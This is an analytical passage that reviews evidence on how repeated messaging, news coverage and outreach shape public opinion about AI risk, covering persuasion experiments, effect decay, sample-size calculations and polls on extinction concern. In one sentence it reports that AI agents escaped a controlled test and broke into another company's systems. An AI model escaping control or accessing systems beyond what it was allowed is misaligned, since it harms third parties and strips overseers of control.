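In the second experiment, the trends were the same whether participants saw highly threatening messages or milder ones, so the degree of threat doesn't explain the rise. It might have come from thinking about climate change every day for a week, or from answering the same questions about it every day.

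Road safety advertisements had less encouraging results. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) varied how much of a campaign against distracted driving people saw over nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the content but also resist it more. They had no detectable effect on attitudes or message fatigue. Most reactions showed no trend over time, but anger increased with each further exposure.

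Attitudes may have had little room to improve, since few people defend texting while driving. The experiment could also have missed small changes, because its 1,416 observations include repeated answers from the same people. But the rise in anger is a concern for anyone planning daily advertisements. Organizers who tracked only attitudes would have seen no change and might have concluded that the extra advertisements were harmless.

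Daily articles changed opinions more in Secară and Opre's own experiment. On twelve days over two weeks, 228 people in Romania, mostly young women, each read one article of about 450 to 500 words. One group read about the benefits of dietary supplements, another read about their harms, and a third read both kinds of article. A control group read about space exploration.

People who read about harms came to view supplements much less favourably, with a standardised effect of 1.02 between the first and last surveys. The change among people who read about benefits was 0.30. At the end of the two weeks, the difference between the people who read about harms and the control group was only 0.32, so quoting the before-and-after figure alone would make the articles sound three times as effective.

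People who read both kinds of article also became less favourable, by 0.50. That might mean bad news affects people more than good news, which would help those who warn about AI. But a technical error gave these participants a negative article the day before each survey, so they may just have remembered the last thing they read.

The experiment doesn't show how much the repetition contributed, because nobody read only one article. The first article might have produced most of the effect. The platform also removed people who missed a day, and 117 of the 345 who enrolled dropped out, but a real audience would include many such people.

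### The same warning thirty times

Perceived risk rose and then fell with repetition in an experiment on 138 students at Peking University. Each student read 60 short posts in the style of the Chinese social network Weibo. Of these, 3, 9, 15, 21 or 30 reported, in three slightly different wordings, that an energy drink contained illegal additives. The rest were neutral.

The students then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the drink was to damage their health, how serious the harm might be and how worried they were, and the researchers averaged the three answers. Students who had seen the report 9, 15 or 21 times gave higher ratings than those who had seen it 3 times. Students who had seen it 30 times gave lower ratings than the middle groups, and their ratings were not distinguishable from those of students who had seen it 3 times.

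The result is statistically fairly strong, but there were fewer than thirty students per group, so the true turning point could be some way from the one observed. Because everyone saw the report at least three times, the experiment can't show what a second exposure adds to the first, or whether thirty repetitions are worse than none.

Reading thirty copies of a report in one sitting is also very different from following months of news. The students had no time to forget the warning between exposures, while a newspaper reader may have days or weeks. In the group with the most repetition, every second post was about the same drink, so a student could reasonably have concluded that something odd was going on, perhaps that someone was trying to damage the brand.

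News about AI also brings new information, whereas the students kept reading the same report. Newspaper readers can also skip articles. The experiment is a reason not to show people the same advertisement thirty times in an afternoon, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of thirty different articles over a year.

### How quickly do effects fade?

A short article or video can still have some effect a week later. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, using messages about whether the US government should break up large technology companies. Participants in one experiment read two articles, and those in the other watched a video. MSNBC-branded messages argued for a breakup, and Fox News-branded messages argued against it. Control groups saw material about groceries or cooking.

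Participants then chose which of nine companies the government should break up, and chose again about a week later. The table shows how much each message shifted the number of companies chosen in the direction it argued for.

| Message | Effect immediately | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Fox News articles | 0.21 | About 0 |
| MSNBC video | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Fox News video | 0.31 | 0.11 |

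The results differ across rows, and the effect of the MSNBC articles appears to have grown. Chance is a better explanation for this apparent growth than the "sleeper effect" some theorists have proposed, in which persuasion increases with time, because later research has found that effect only in limited circumstances. The average of the four effects fell from about 0.29 to about 0.15, so about half remained after a week.

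Fewer than two in five participants in the article experiment answered the second survey, compared with 54% in the video experiment. Baum and colleagues found no sign that dropout depended on which message people saw, but people who keep answering surveys about technology companies may be more interested in the subject than people who stop.

Other experiments have found both slower and faster decay. Baum and colleagues cite one in which the effect fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives an example of much faster decay. News that presented the enlargement of the European Union as a matter of political strategy raised political cynicism by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, compared with news about the issues, but the difference had fallen to 0.02 a week later.

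The effects of political advertisements may fade even faster. An analysis of the 2000 US presidential election estimated that their effect halved in about four days. In lower-level races, it halved in one or two days.

Even so, early advertisements in 2000 still had some effect on election day. If the effect had a half-life of four days and campaigns advertised steadily, about 70% of what remained on election day should have come from the last week's advertisements. The researchers found that only about half did, and that the rest came from the five weeks before. Part of the effect must therefore have lasted longer than a four-day half-life implies, unless campaigns advertised less as the election approached, which would be strange.

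The longest recent follow-up of this kind comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI models with human persuaders on British policy issues. They contacted 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9 (about 15% of the original effect), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (about 5%). The conversations had lasted about 15 minutes, far longer than most people spend on an article.

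Corrections of factual mistakes seem to last better. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people discussed a common misconception with an AI, read a textbook passage about it, or had an unrelated AI conversation as a control. Relative to the control group, the discussion initially lowered belief in the misconception by 29.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the textbook passage lowered it by 16.9. In follow-ups over two months, these effects shrank to about 20 and 12 points, roughly 70% of their initial size.

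By the two-month survey, 20% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 8% of the textbook readers. But the people who left had started with about the same strength of belief as those who stayed, so dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

People who have learned the correct answer to a misconception seldom hear anyone argue for the old one, but they keep hearing both sides of a policy question, which has no correct answer. AI risk messages contain both settled facts and contested claims. A reader might remember for months that Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about AI, while their estimate of the chance of extinction returns to its earlier level. Follow-up surveys should therefore test what people remember as well as what they believe.

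Effects can also last because a message leads people to look for more information. In a field experiment called America in One Room, more than 500 randomly selected American voters spent a weekend discussing five major national issues. About a year later, their voting intentions and actual votes differed from those of a control group. Siu and Bradburn, in *Can deliberation have lasting effects*, attribute the difference to greater political engagement.

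People who become more engaged presumably read more news and talk more about politics, and each article or conversation is another exposure. A talk that gets someone to follow AI news for a year could therefore have a lasting effect even if they forget the talk. But a weekend with experts and fellow citizens is much more exposure than five headlines, so there is little reason to expect the headlines to have the same effect.

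### Why accumulation is so hard to measure

Accumulation is the effect that a later exposure adds to that of earlier ones. Baum and colleagues tried to measure it in an earlier experiment, which about 7,400 people started and about 4,500 stayed in for all three waves. Participants read articles that supported or opposed legalising marijuana, or that were about grocery shopping. Some read two marijuana articles arguing the same side, one in each of the first two weeks, and others read about grocery shopping in the first week and marijuana in the second.

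A single Fox News article made opinions more conservative by 0.13 standard deviations immediately and by 0.21 two weeks later, while a single MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. The later Fox News figure doesn't isolate how long the first article's effect lasted, because these participants had chosen a second article for themselves in between. The results were also too imprecise to show whether effects accumulate. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of two Fox News articles ran from about −5 to almost 6 times the effect of one, so the second article could have tripled the effect or reversed it.

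The experiment had nine combinations of first and second article, and no combination had more than 148 people. But a simpler design would also need an enormous sample. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the standardised effect that the researcher wants to detect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

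Suppose one message has an effect of 0.10 and a second message adds 0.03. To measure what the second message adds, a researcher has to compare people who saw two messages with people who saw one, and these groups differ by only 0.03. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting that difference takes about eleven times as many people as detecting the first message's effect.

| Effect to detect | People needed per group | Recruits per group if 61% stay |
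|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 640 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 10,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 28,600 |

The last column uses the share of participants who stayed to the end of the marijuana experiment. The researcher would have to recruit two groups of 28,600, or 57,200 people in total, more than five times as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all their headline experiments combined. Baum and colleagues also judged that a large enough test would not be feasible for most researchers. They calculated that even if the second Fox News article had added as much as the first, an experiment with three groups would need about 12,000 people and one with all nine combinations about 36,000.

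The climate panel could also have missed a modest gain from repetition. If half of its 2,588 participants had seen one message and half had seen three, it would have had 80% power to detect only differences of at least 0.11. Its finding that three messages were no more persuasive than one is compatible with a true gain of 0.05.

The added effect of repetition may be easier to detect for AI risk than Baum and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Five headlines had a standardised effect of about 0.2 on how capable people think AI is of causing a catastrophe. If a second set of headlines added half that effect, or 0.10, a researcher could detect the addition with about 2,570 recruits per group. If the second set added only a tenth of the first effect, even the sample of 57,200 would be too small.

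Asking people for their opinions before the first message would also help. If these answers have a correlation *r* with the final ones, adjusting for them multiplies the required sample by about 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls from 17,400 people per group to about 6,300. The correlation will probably be lower over several weeks than over ten minutes, so the reduction would be smaller.

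### What reminders could do

A campaign's effect depends heavily on whether the effects of repeated messages add up. Suppose a message raises people's average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, half of the remaining effect fades each week, and some people get reminders one and two weeks later. Each reminder might restore the effect to five points, or it might add another five points to whatever is left. The table shows the effect each week, just after any message that arrives that week.

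| Weeks after first message | One message | Three messages, each restoring the effect to 5 | Three messages, each adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If reminders only restore the effect, then after two weeks of reminders it fades just as it would have after a single message, but two weeks later. If reminders add to the effect, the peak is much higher, but three messages still leave less effect after four weeks than one message had after one week. By week ten, almost no effect remains in any column.

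A continuous campaign would do better. If each reminder restores the effect to five points, weekly reminders would produce an average effect of about 3.6 points over a year, and reminders every four weeks would produce about 1.7 points. Reminding people every four weeks would therefore produce almost half the effect with a quarter of the messages, and would probably annoy them less.

These numbers depend heavily on how the effect fades. If it falls by half in ten days and then stays at that level, as in one of the experiments that Baum and colleagues cite, a single message still has an effect of 2.5 points a month later. Reminders that only restore the original five points could then add at most 2.5 points, however often people received them.

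## Have more coverage and campaigning moved public opinion as a whole?

Americans are now about five times as likely to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction as they were in December 2022. But when YouGov asked directly how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, the answers in spring 2026 were almost the same as in spring 2023. Outreach may well have helped spread the idea, but nobody has separated its effect from those of ChatGPT, fears about jobs and the news.

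### The idea has spread further than the worry

The best record of awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which has repeatedly asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction. AI appeared on 7% of lists in December 2022, 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. The share was 24% in a survey of 300 people, reported no later than December 2025 in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and had reached 34% by late August 2026.

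In the first rise, the share of people who named AI grew by 78%, from 6.9% to 12.3%. The Existential Risk Observatory's report gives the growth as 178%, but that is the second share as a percentage of the first. If both rounds had 350 participants, which fits the percentages, 24 people named AI in the first round and 43 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seventy.

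The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The two later rises, of nine and ten points, probably aren't, because the margin of error for the difference between two samples of 300 is six or seven points here. The organisation also believes that awareness is now rising faster. If the 24% survey took place in December 2025, awareness has since risen by more than a point a month, compared with about half a point a month before. That difference could also be chance with samples this small, and it would be smaller if the survey took place earlier.

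The Existential Risk Observatory calls the method rough and notes that some participants don't take every question seriously. Whether someone includes AI in a list with only three places also depends on what else they fear. The Covid-19 pandemic was still recent in December 2022, and if fewer people now list a pandemic, more could list AI without having become more worried about it.

The results of YouGov's question about concern are very different. In YouGov's two polls of April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. A year later the share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, which summarises a YouGov survey. It recovered to 43% in June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found 45% at the start of April 2026. The fall and the recovery are both too large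 to plausibly be sampling error, but the share was almost unchanged over the three years as a whole.

Other pollsters have asked broader questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI does more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share who think it does more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

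| Answer | 2023 | 2024 to mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 36% | 45% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | | 34% | 46% |
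| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | | 44% | 53% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | | 64% | 71% |

How much American opinion of AI has changed depends on the starting date. In polls, Americans have turned sharply against AI since late 2024, but much of that shift returned opinion to its level in 2023, the first year of ChatGPT. Compared with 2023, hardly anything has changed except awareness.

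Awareness nearly tripled after April 2023, while concern ended where it began. The samples differ, but another explanation is that asking about a danger directly gives people the idea. In April 2023, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then named some causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons alone. Logically, the second figure should be no higher than the first, since nuclear weapons are one of the ways the human race could end, but a named danger is easier to worry about. Many people who called themselves concerned about AI in 2023 had probably never thought of it as a cause of extinction until YouGov mentioned it, and by 2026 more of them thought of it unprompted.

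Many Americans also took the risk from AI seriously before the campaigns of 2023. Monmouth University found that 44% were at least somewhat worried in 2015 that intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence, and 55% were in early 2023.

The alarming polls of September 2026 don't show whether concern has risen since the spring. Quinnipiac University found 73% concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", 28 points above YouGov's April figure. But a potential threat to survival is a weaker claim than the end of the human race, which YouGov asked about. Quinnipiac also got a definite answer from 98% of its respondents, while 18% of YouGov's chose "not sure". Excluding everyone without an opinion narrows the gap to about 20 points. Neither pollster asked the other's question, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the wording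 and how much to nearly six months of news.

A poll for Politico that same month found that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) combines these groups and reports that more than half the country believes AI could wipe out humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) points out that the poll followed warnings from industry figures, but a single poll can't show that the warnings changed anyone's answer.

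### Other reasons for the change

ChatGPT, rather than outreach, may explain the rise in early 2023. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring most people in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys had heard of it. The Observatory suggests that media coverage of ChatGPT caused the first rise in awareness. Its view deserves some weight because it exists to raise awareness and so has an incentive to credit outreach.

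The timing in Pew's polls fits this too. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited hardly changed between November 2021 and December 2022, although the 2021 question had a longer introduction. The share then rose between December 2022 and August 2023. It has stayed within two points of the August level since, although advocates went on writing books, making videos and organising letters for three more years. Their work may have prevented a fall as people got used to the technology.

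Concern has risen among young adults, even though the overall average has stayed flat. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the "more concerned" share among people under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Gallup found a similar rise in the share of this age group who think AI does more harm than good, from 30% to 47%.

Worry about jobs seems to explain this better than fear of extinction. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points in Pew's polls, compared with 7 points for all adults. Gallup found a rise of 13 points among young adults in a single year. As early as April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. Yet a few months later, Pew found that young adults were the age group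 least likely to be more concerned than excited. If fear of extinction drove the answers to Pew's question, young adults should have been the most worried from the start.

The same thing happened among adults as a whole between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, and the share expecting it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also shows that the share of workers who feared AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about AI in other ways. That doesn't prove that job fears cause the other pessimism, since people who dislike AI may believe every bad prediction about it.

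Young people also watch a lot of online video, where much outreach about AI risk appears, so their age doesn't rule out outreach as a cause. A better test would survey the same young people repeatedly over a year and ask which videos they had watched.

The effect of using AI is harder to guess. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never did, though frequent users were probably also younger. On broader questions, the relationship is reversed. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. If using AI reassures people, concern would have fallen as millions started using it, and other influences must have pushed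 concern back up.

There were several security incidents in the summer of 2026. In the best known, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that this "rogue AI summer", together with faster progress in AI, may explain the jump in awareness to 34%. This seems plausible, since it takes less imagination to fear losing control of AI after a company admits that it briefly lost control of some.

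But the effects of outreach and incidents are hard to separate. Advocates had spent years saying that AI systems might escape human control, so journalists who covered the break-in could draw on that argument and call the people who had made it. Without those advocates, newspapers might have reported the same event as an ordinary hacking story. Incidents also help outreach, because publishers and donors are more interested in AI risk when it is already in the news. Even a perfect correlation between outreach and public concern would not show which came first.

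### Polls around campaign moments

Pollsters in this field rarely happen to ask the same question shortly before and after a campaign event, but when they do, the event can serve as a natural experiment. If little else happened in between, a change in the answers is reasonable evidence of the event's effect, even though researchers did not assign anyone to hear about it.

Two polls help in judging the effect of the March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause on some AI development, but both were taken after it appeared. In early April, 69% of Americans supported a pause when YouGov described the letter to them. Between 7 and 11 April, support was 61% with the same wording. The letter's effect may have begun to fade, as the effects of single messages usually do. But only about a third of the 1,000 people in the second poll saw that wording, and they had just answered questions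 on nine ways for humanity to end, including nuclear war and asteroids, which might have made a pause on AI research seem less urgent. Without a poll from before the letter, we can say at most that support was no longer rising two or three weeks after it appeared.

Rethink Priorities measured everyday worry about AI in April and June 2023, before and after the Center for AI Safety's statement in May, and found almost no difference. YouGov's polls cover a longer period and show a similar result. Concern about extinction was 46% in April and 43% in November, although the statement, the newspaper articles about it and a summer of interviews with worried scientists came in between. Without them, concern might have dropped further, to something like the 36% of late 2024.

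*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in September 2025. The nearest polls with the same question before and after publication are from June 2025 and April 2026. Concern rose from 43% to 45%, well within the margin of error. The polls are much too far apart to isolate the book's effect, but a large and lasting effect on the public should have shown up in them unless something else offset it.

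YouGov conducted a poll for Yahoo in late October 2025, much closer to the book's publication. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), 61% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, contrary to the book's premise. But this result doesn't show whether that share changed after the book came out.

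The book could also have helped to raise awareness from 15% to 24% if the Observatory ran its second survey in November 2025. If the survey ran in August, the book could have contributed only through advance publicity. Anyone who publishes a series like this should print the interview dates next to the results.

The most closely watched moment came on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Other technology leaders supported him. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, The Straits Times reports. The September poll surveyed 1,277 people. If August's sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points, which is more than the three-point rise.

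In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news about the calls for a slowdown. If the three-point rise was real and came entirely from these people, about 4% of them changed their answer. No ordinary outreach campaign could hope to reach so many people, or to have messengers with less reason to exaggerate the danger than people warning about their own product. But the question was about the harm AI does now, and a person might take Amodei's warning seriously without thinking that AI had already made society worse.

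In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, 53% did. The summer's security incidents, the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the calls for a slowdown all came between the two polls, but had no visible effect on answers to this question. They might have changed answers to a question about extinction, but Quinnipiac didn't ask one in March.

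Opinion about AI can still change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2 points, which may be chance. The rise in opposition was not due to AI in general becoming more prominent, because the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI stayed about the same.

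More frequent polls would make these natural experiments much more useful. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) reports on a wave of about 5,600 respondents from Pulse, a repeated survey run by Rethink Priorities. The organisation had wanted to run Pulse every month, partly to track responses to particular events, but a change in funding made it quarterly. A letter, a model release and a scandal can all happen between two quarterly waves, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

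### Does the amount of coverage matter more than what it says?

The sociologist Allan Mazur, who studied disputes over nuclear power and fluoridated drinking water, argued in the 1980s that more news coverage of a controversial technology increases opposition to it, even if the reporting is balanced, and that opposition shrinks when coverage declines. In his account, most readers don't follow the arguments closely. They notice that people disagree about whether the technology is safe, and they err on the side of caution.

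If Mazur's theory is true of AI, advocates wouldn't need to win debates, only to keep them going, but concern would disappear once journalists lost interest. The dip in YouGov's series in late 2024 looks a little like this, but Pew's figure showed no such dip. Testing the theory properly would require a monthly count of news stories about AI risk.

In the experiment with mock newspaper articles, the negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on the seven-point scale and the positive one raised it by 0.24, so tone matters, contrary to a strict version of the theory. But if the effects add up, reading one of each would still lower support by 0.43 points. Balanced coverage could therefore turn readers against AI because bad news affects them more than good news, and reading more of it would move them further. Nobody in the experiment read both articles, so adding the effects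 is only an assumption.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White, 2017) reports the best experiment on news coverage as a whole. The researchers persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part. Small groups of outlets agreed to publish articles on the same broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and the researchers randomly chose which of two weeks the articles would run. They then compared how much Americans discussed that area on Twitter in the two weeks.

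The articles increased discussion by about 63% of a normal day's volume, or roughly 13,000 additional posts over the week. A normal day therefore had about 21,000 posts and a normal week about 147,000, so the week's total grew by about 9%. That is still impressive for a handful of small outlets. Opinions in the posts also shifted about two percentage points towards the articles' position.

The random timing makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of years with heavy and light coverage, because it rules out journalists responding to public interest. But posts don't directly measure beliefs. Some people may have already held an opinion and only had a reason to express it that week, and people who post about policy aren't typical of the public. The experiment shows that several outlets covering a subject together can increase public discussion of it across the country. For AI risk,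 similar coverage might raise awareness rather than people's estimates of how likely extinction is.

Public opinion on climate change has been tracked for longer. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of Americans' concern from 2002 to 2010, and tested which of several influences best predicted its rises and falls. The state of the economy and what politicians said and did had the largest effects. News coverage also mattered, but the amount of coverage depended largely on those same two factors. Publicising scientific information had very little effect, and extreme weather had no detectable effect.

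With only 36 quarters of data and many possible influences, a few unusual years could have changed the result considerably. Voters could also be influencing politicians, who read polls. Still, the study suggests that a campaign can't simply buy more coverage. An organisation might get more lasting coverage by persuading a senator to hold hearings than by publishing another twenty articles, although the climate data don't show how to do that.

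American politicians split over climate along party lines, and their voters followed. If the same happens with AI, more coverage could make one party's voters more worried and the other's less, without changing the average. The signs are mixed. In the Politico poll, equal shares of left and right thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But in the poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. WHDH's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes a similar gap, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying that AI is moving too fast. President Trump has also called the warnings a hoax.

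### Why polls miss most outreach

Even successful outreach is usually too small for a national poll to detect. Suppose 10 million American adults watch a video about AI risk, and it raises their estimates of the chance of extinction by six percentage points on average. That is about as much as an hour with Nate Soares did at Harvard, so it is a generous assumption. The United States has about 260 million adults. If the other 250 million don't change their estimates, the national average rises by

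(10/260) × 6 ≈ 0.23 percentage points.

Suppose again that people's estimates of extinction risk have a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between two polls of 1,000 people then has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, nearly ten times the video's effect of 0.23 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, a pollster would need about 184,000 people in each poll. The pollster would also have to work quickly, because if half of the effect fades within a week, only 0.12 points will remain.

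A video with a six-point effect would have to reach about 95 million adults, more than a third of the country's adults, to produce a rise larger than the 2.2-point margin. A video with a 1.3-point effect, which is what one short argument achieved in AI Impacts' poll, couldn't do so even if every adult watched it.

View counts overstate the size of an audience. Ten million views may come from six million people, some of whom live abroad, are too young for an adult poll, or stop watching after half a minute. People who click on a video about AI risk are also more likely to have seen the previous one, so ten videos with a million viewers each will usually reach far fewer than ten million different people.

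The flat polls are therefore weak evidence against outreach. They can rule out a large, lasting effect on the whole country, unless something else cancelled it, but they can't distinguish a campaign that worked well on ten million people from one that did nothing. For the same reason, advocates can't take credit for the rising polls.

Awareness rose from 7% to 34%, an increase of about 70 million adults if the Observatory's samples resemble the country. In its surveys with articles and videos, awareness rose for about 40% of participants immediately afterwards. If that rate held for everyone and nobody forgot, outreach would have had to reach 175 million adults to produce the whole rise. If half of the people forgot, showing one item to every adult in the country would make only about 52 million more people aware. Repeated exposure could make up the difference, but exposure on that scale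 has to come mostly from the news and from conversation. Outreach could still have started some of that news, as the statement of May 2023 did.

An organisation that wants to measure its own effect should compare places instead of dates. It could choose twenty of forty cities at random, advertise only in those, and poll all forty a few days later. News stories and new AI models would affect both groups equally. If the advertisements reached 30% of adults in the chosen cities and raised those adults' estimates by six points, the average there would rise by 1.8 points. Detecting that rise would take about 3,000 respondents in each group, or somewhat more because people in the same city tend to resemble each other. A large campaign could afford this if it were willing to wait until the poll is finished before advertising in the other half of its cities.

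## Which messages and messengers achieve more per exposure?

When Americans choose among short messages about AI, they choose those about jobs and children most often and those about extinction least often. Machine learning researchers prefer introductions to AI risk by other machine learning researchers. But the messages people prefer aren't necessarily the ones that change their beliefs most.

### Four meanings of quality

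A message may be better because it changes more minds, is more accurate, suits its audience, or comes from a source the audience trusts. These qualities can conflict. Concentrating on facts made language models more persuasive but less accurate. The Oxford student's fearful article raised perceived risk the most, although readers found it less credible. A news outlet that one audience trusts may put off another.

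A text can also suit its audience by leaving out what they would have resisted. Readers may then enjoy and agree with it without learning why anyone worries about extinction.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

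A message that people picked as best and as worst equally often scored about zero. The jobs theme had the highest average score and existential risk the lowest. The children theme also did well, and its three messages had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance can't explain any large gaps between them.

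The scores are relative, because every question forces respondents to pick a best and a worst message. One theme would still come first and another last whether all 18 messages would persuade people to act or none would. Respondents were also only choosing between messages, and people are not always good at predicting what will make them act.

Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure whether any message changed a belief. A message about jobs may win because it repeats a worry that people already have. In the group's earlier survey of five countries, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on employment. A message about extinction could change more beliefs because fewer people have thought about the subject. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but those readers weren't asked whether they found the headlines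 compelling.

Researchers also can't safely infer an effect on action from an effect on beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people. Language models tried to change people's attitudes and behaviour, including whether they signed real petitions and gave money to charity. The models had sizable effects on behaviour, but the researchers found no evidence that these correlated with the effects on attitudes. If short written messages work the same way, organisations that want signatures need different tests from organisations that want people to understand the risk.

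Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. Better writing might similarly have raised the score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

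The messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, which complicates the conclusion that people ignore distant catastrophes. Such weapons could kill millions of people, but they are familiar. Messages about extinction may do poorly mainly because people can't picture how it would happen, rather than because the disaster is so large.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid progress in AI unrealistic, and they remember information better when it relates to their own lives. These effects are familiar from other subjects, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that they explain reactions to AI risk.

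They also argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not produced mass mobilisation. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose alongside news about the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. But the absence of a mass movement counts against messages about jobs too, because AI's effect on jobs had also been in the news for years, and the same five-country survey found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

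The people who ran the test have a stake in campaigns. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. One works for Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns for charities and political clients, and one works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. An agency benefits if clients believe the choice of message matters a lot. But it has no obvious reason to favor messages about jobs over messages about extinction, and the paper treats extinction as a real danger.

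Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to policies that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A law passed after a chatbot harms a child could require independent audits and safety tests before release, and regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The summary of the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", but the full paper warns that campaigns could stall at measures such as age restrictions on chatbots.

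### The case for saying it plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had argued for the opposite approach in its 2024 communications strategy, more than a year before this test. MIRI wants major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide until people know how to build them safely. It believes politicians will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that such systems could kill everyone, "including their children".

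MIRI gives three reasons for speaking bluntly. Many other organisations already offer a milder message, while some of their staff privately agree with MIRI. Audiences are tired of politics as usual and notice manipulation. And MIRI thinks that only the full message will motivate the drastic measures it wants.

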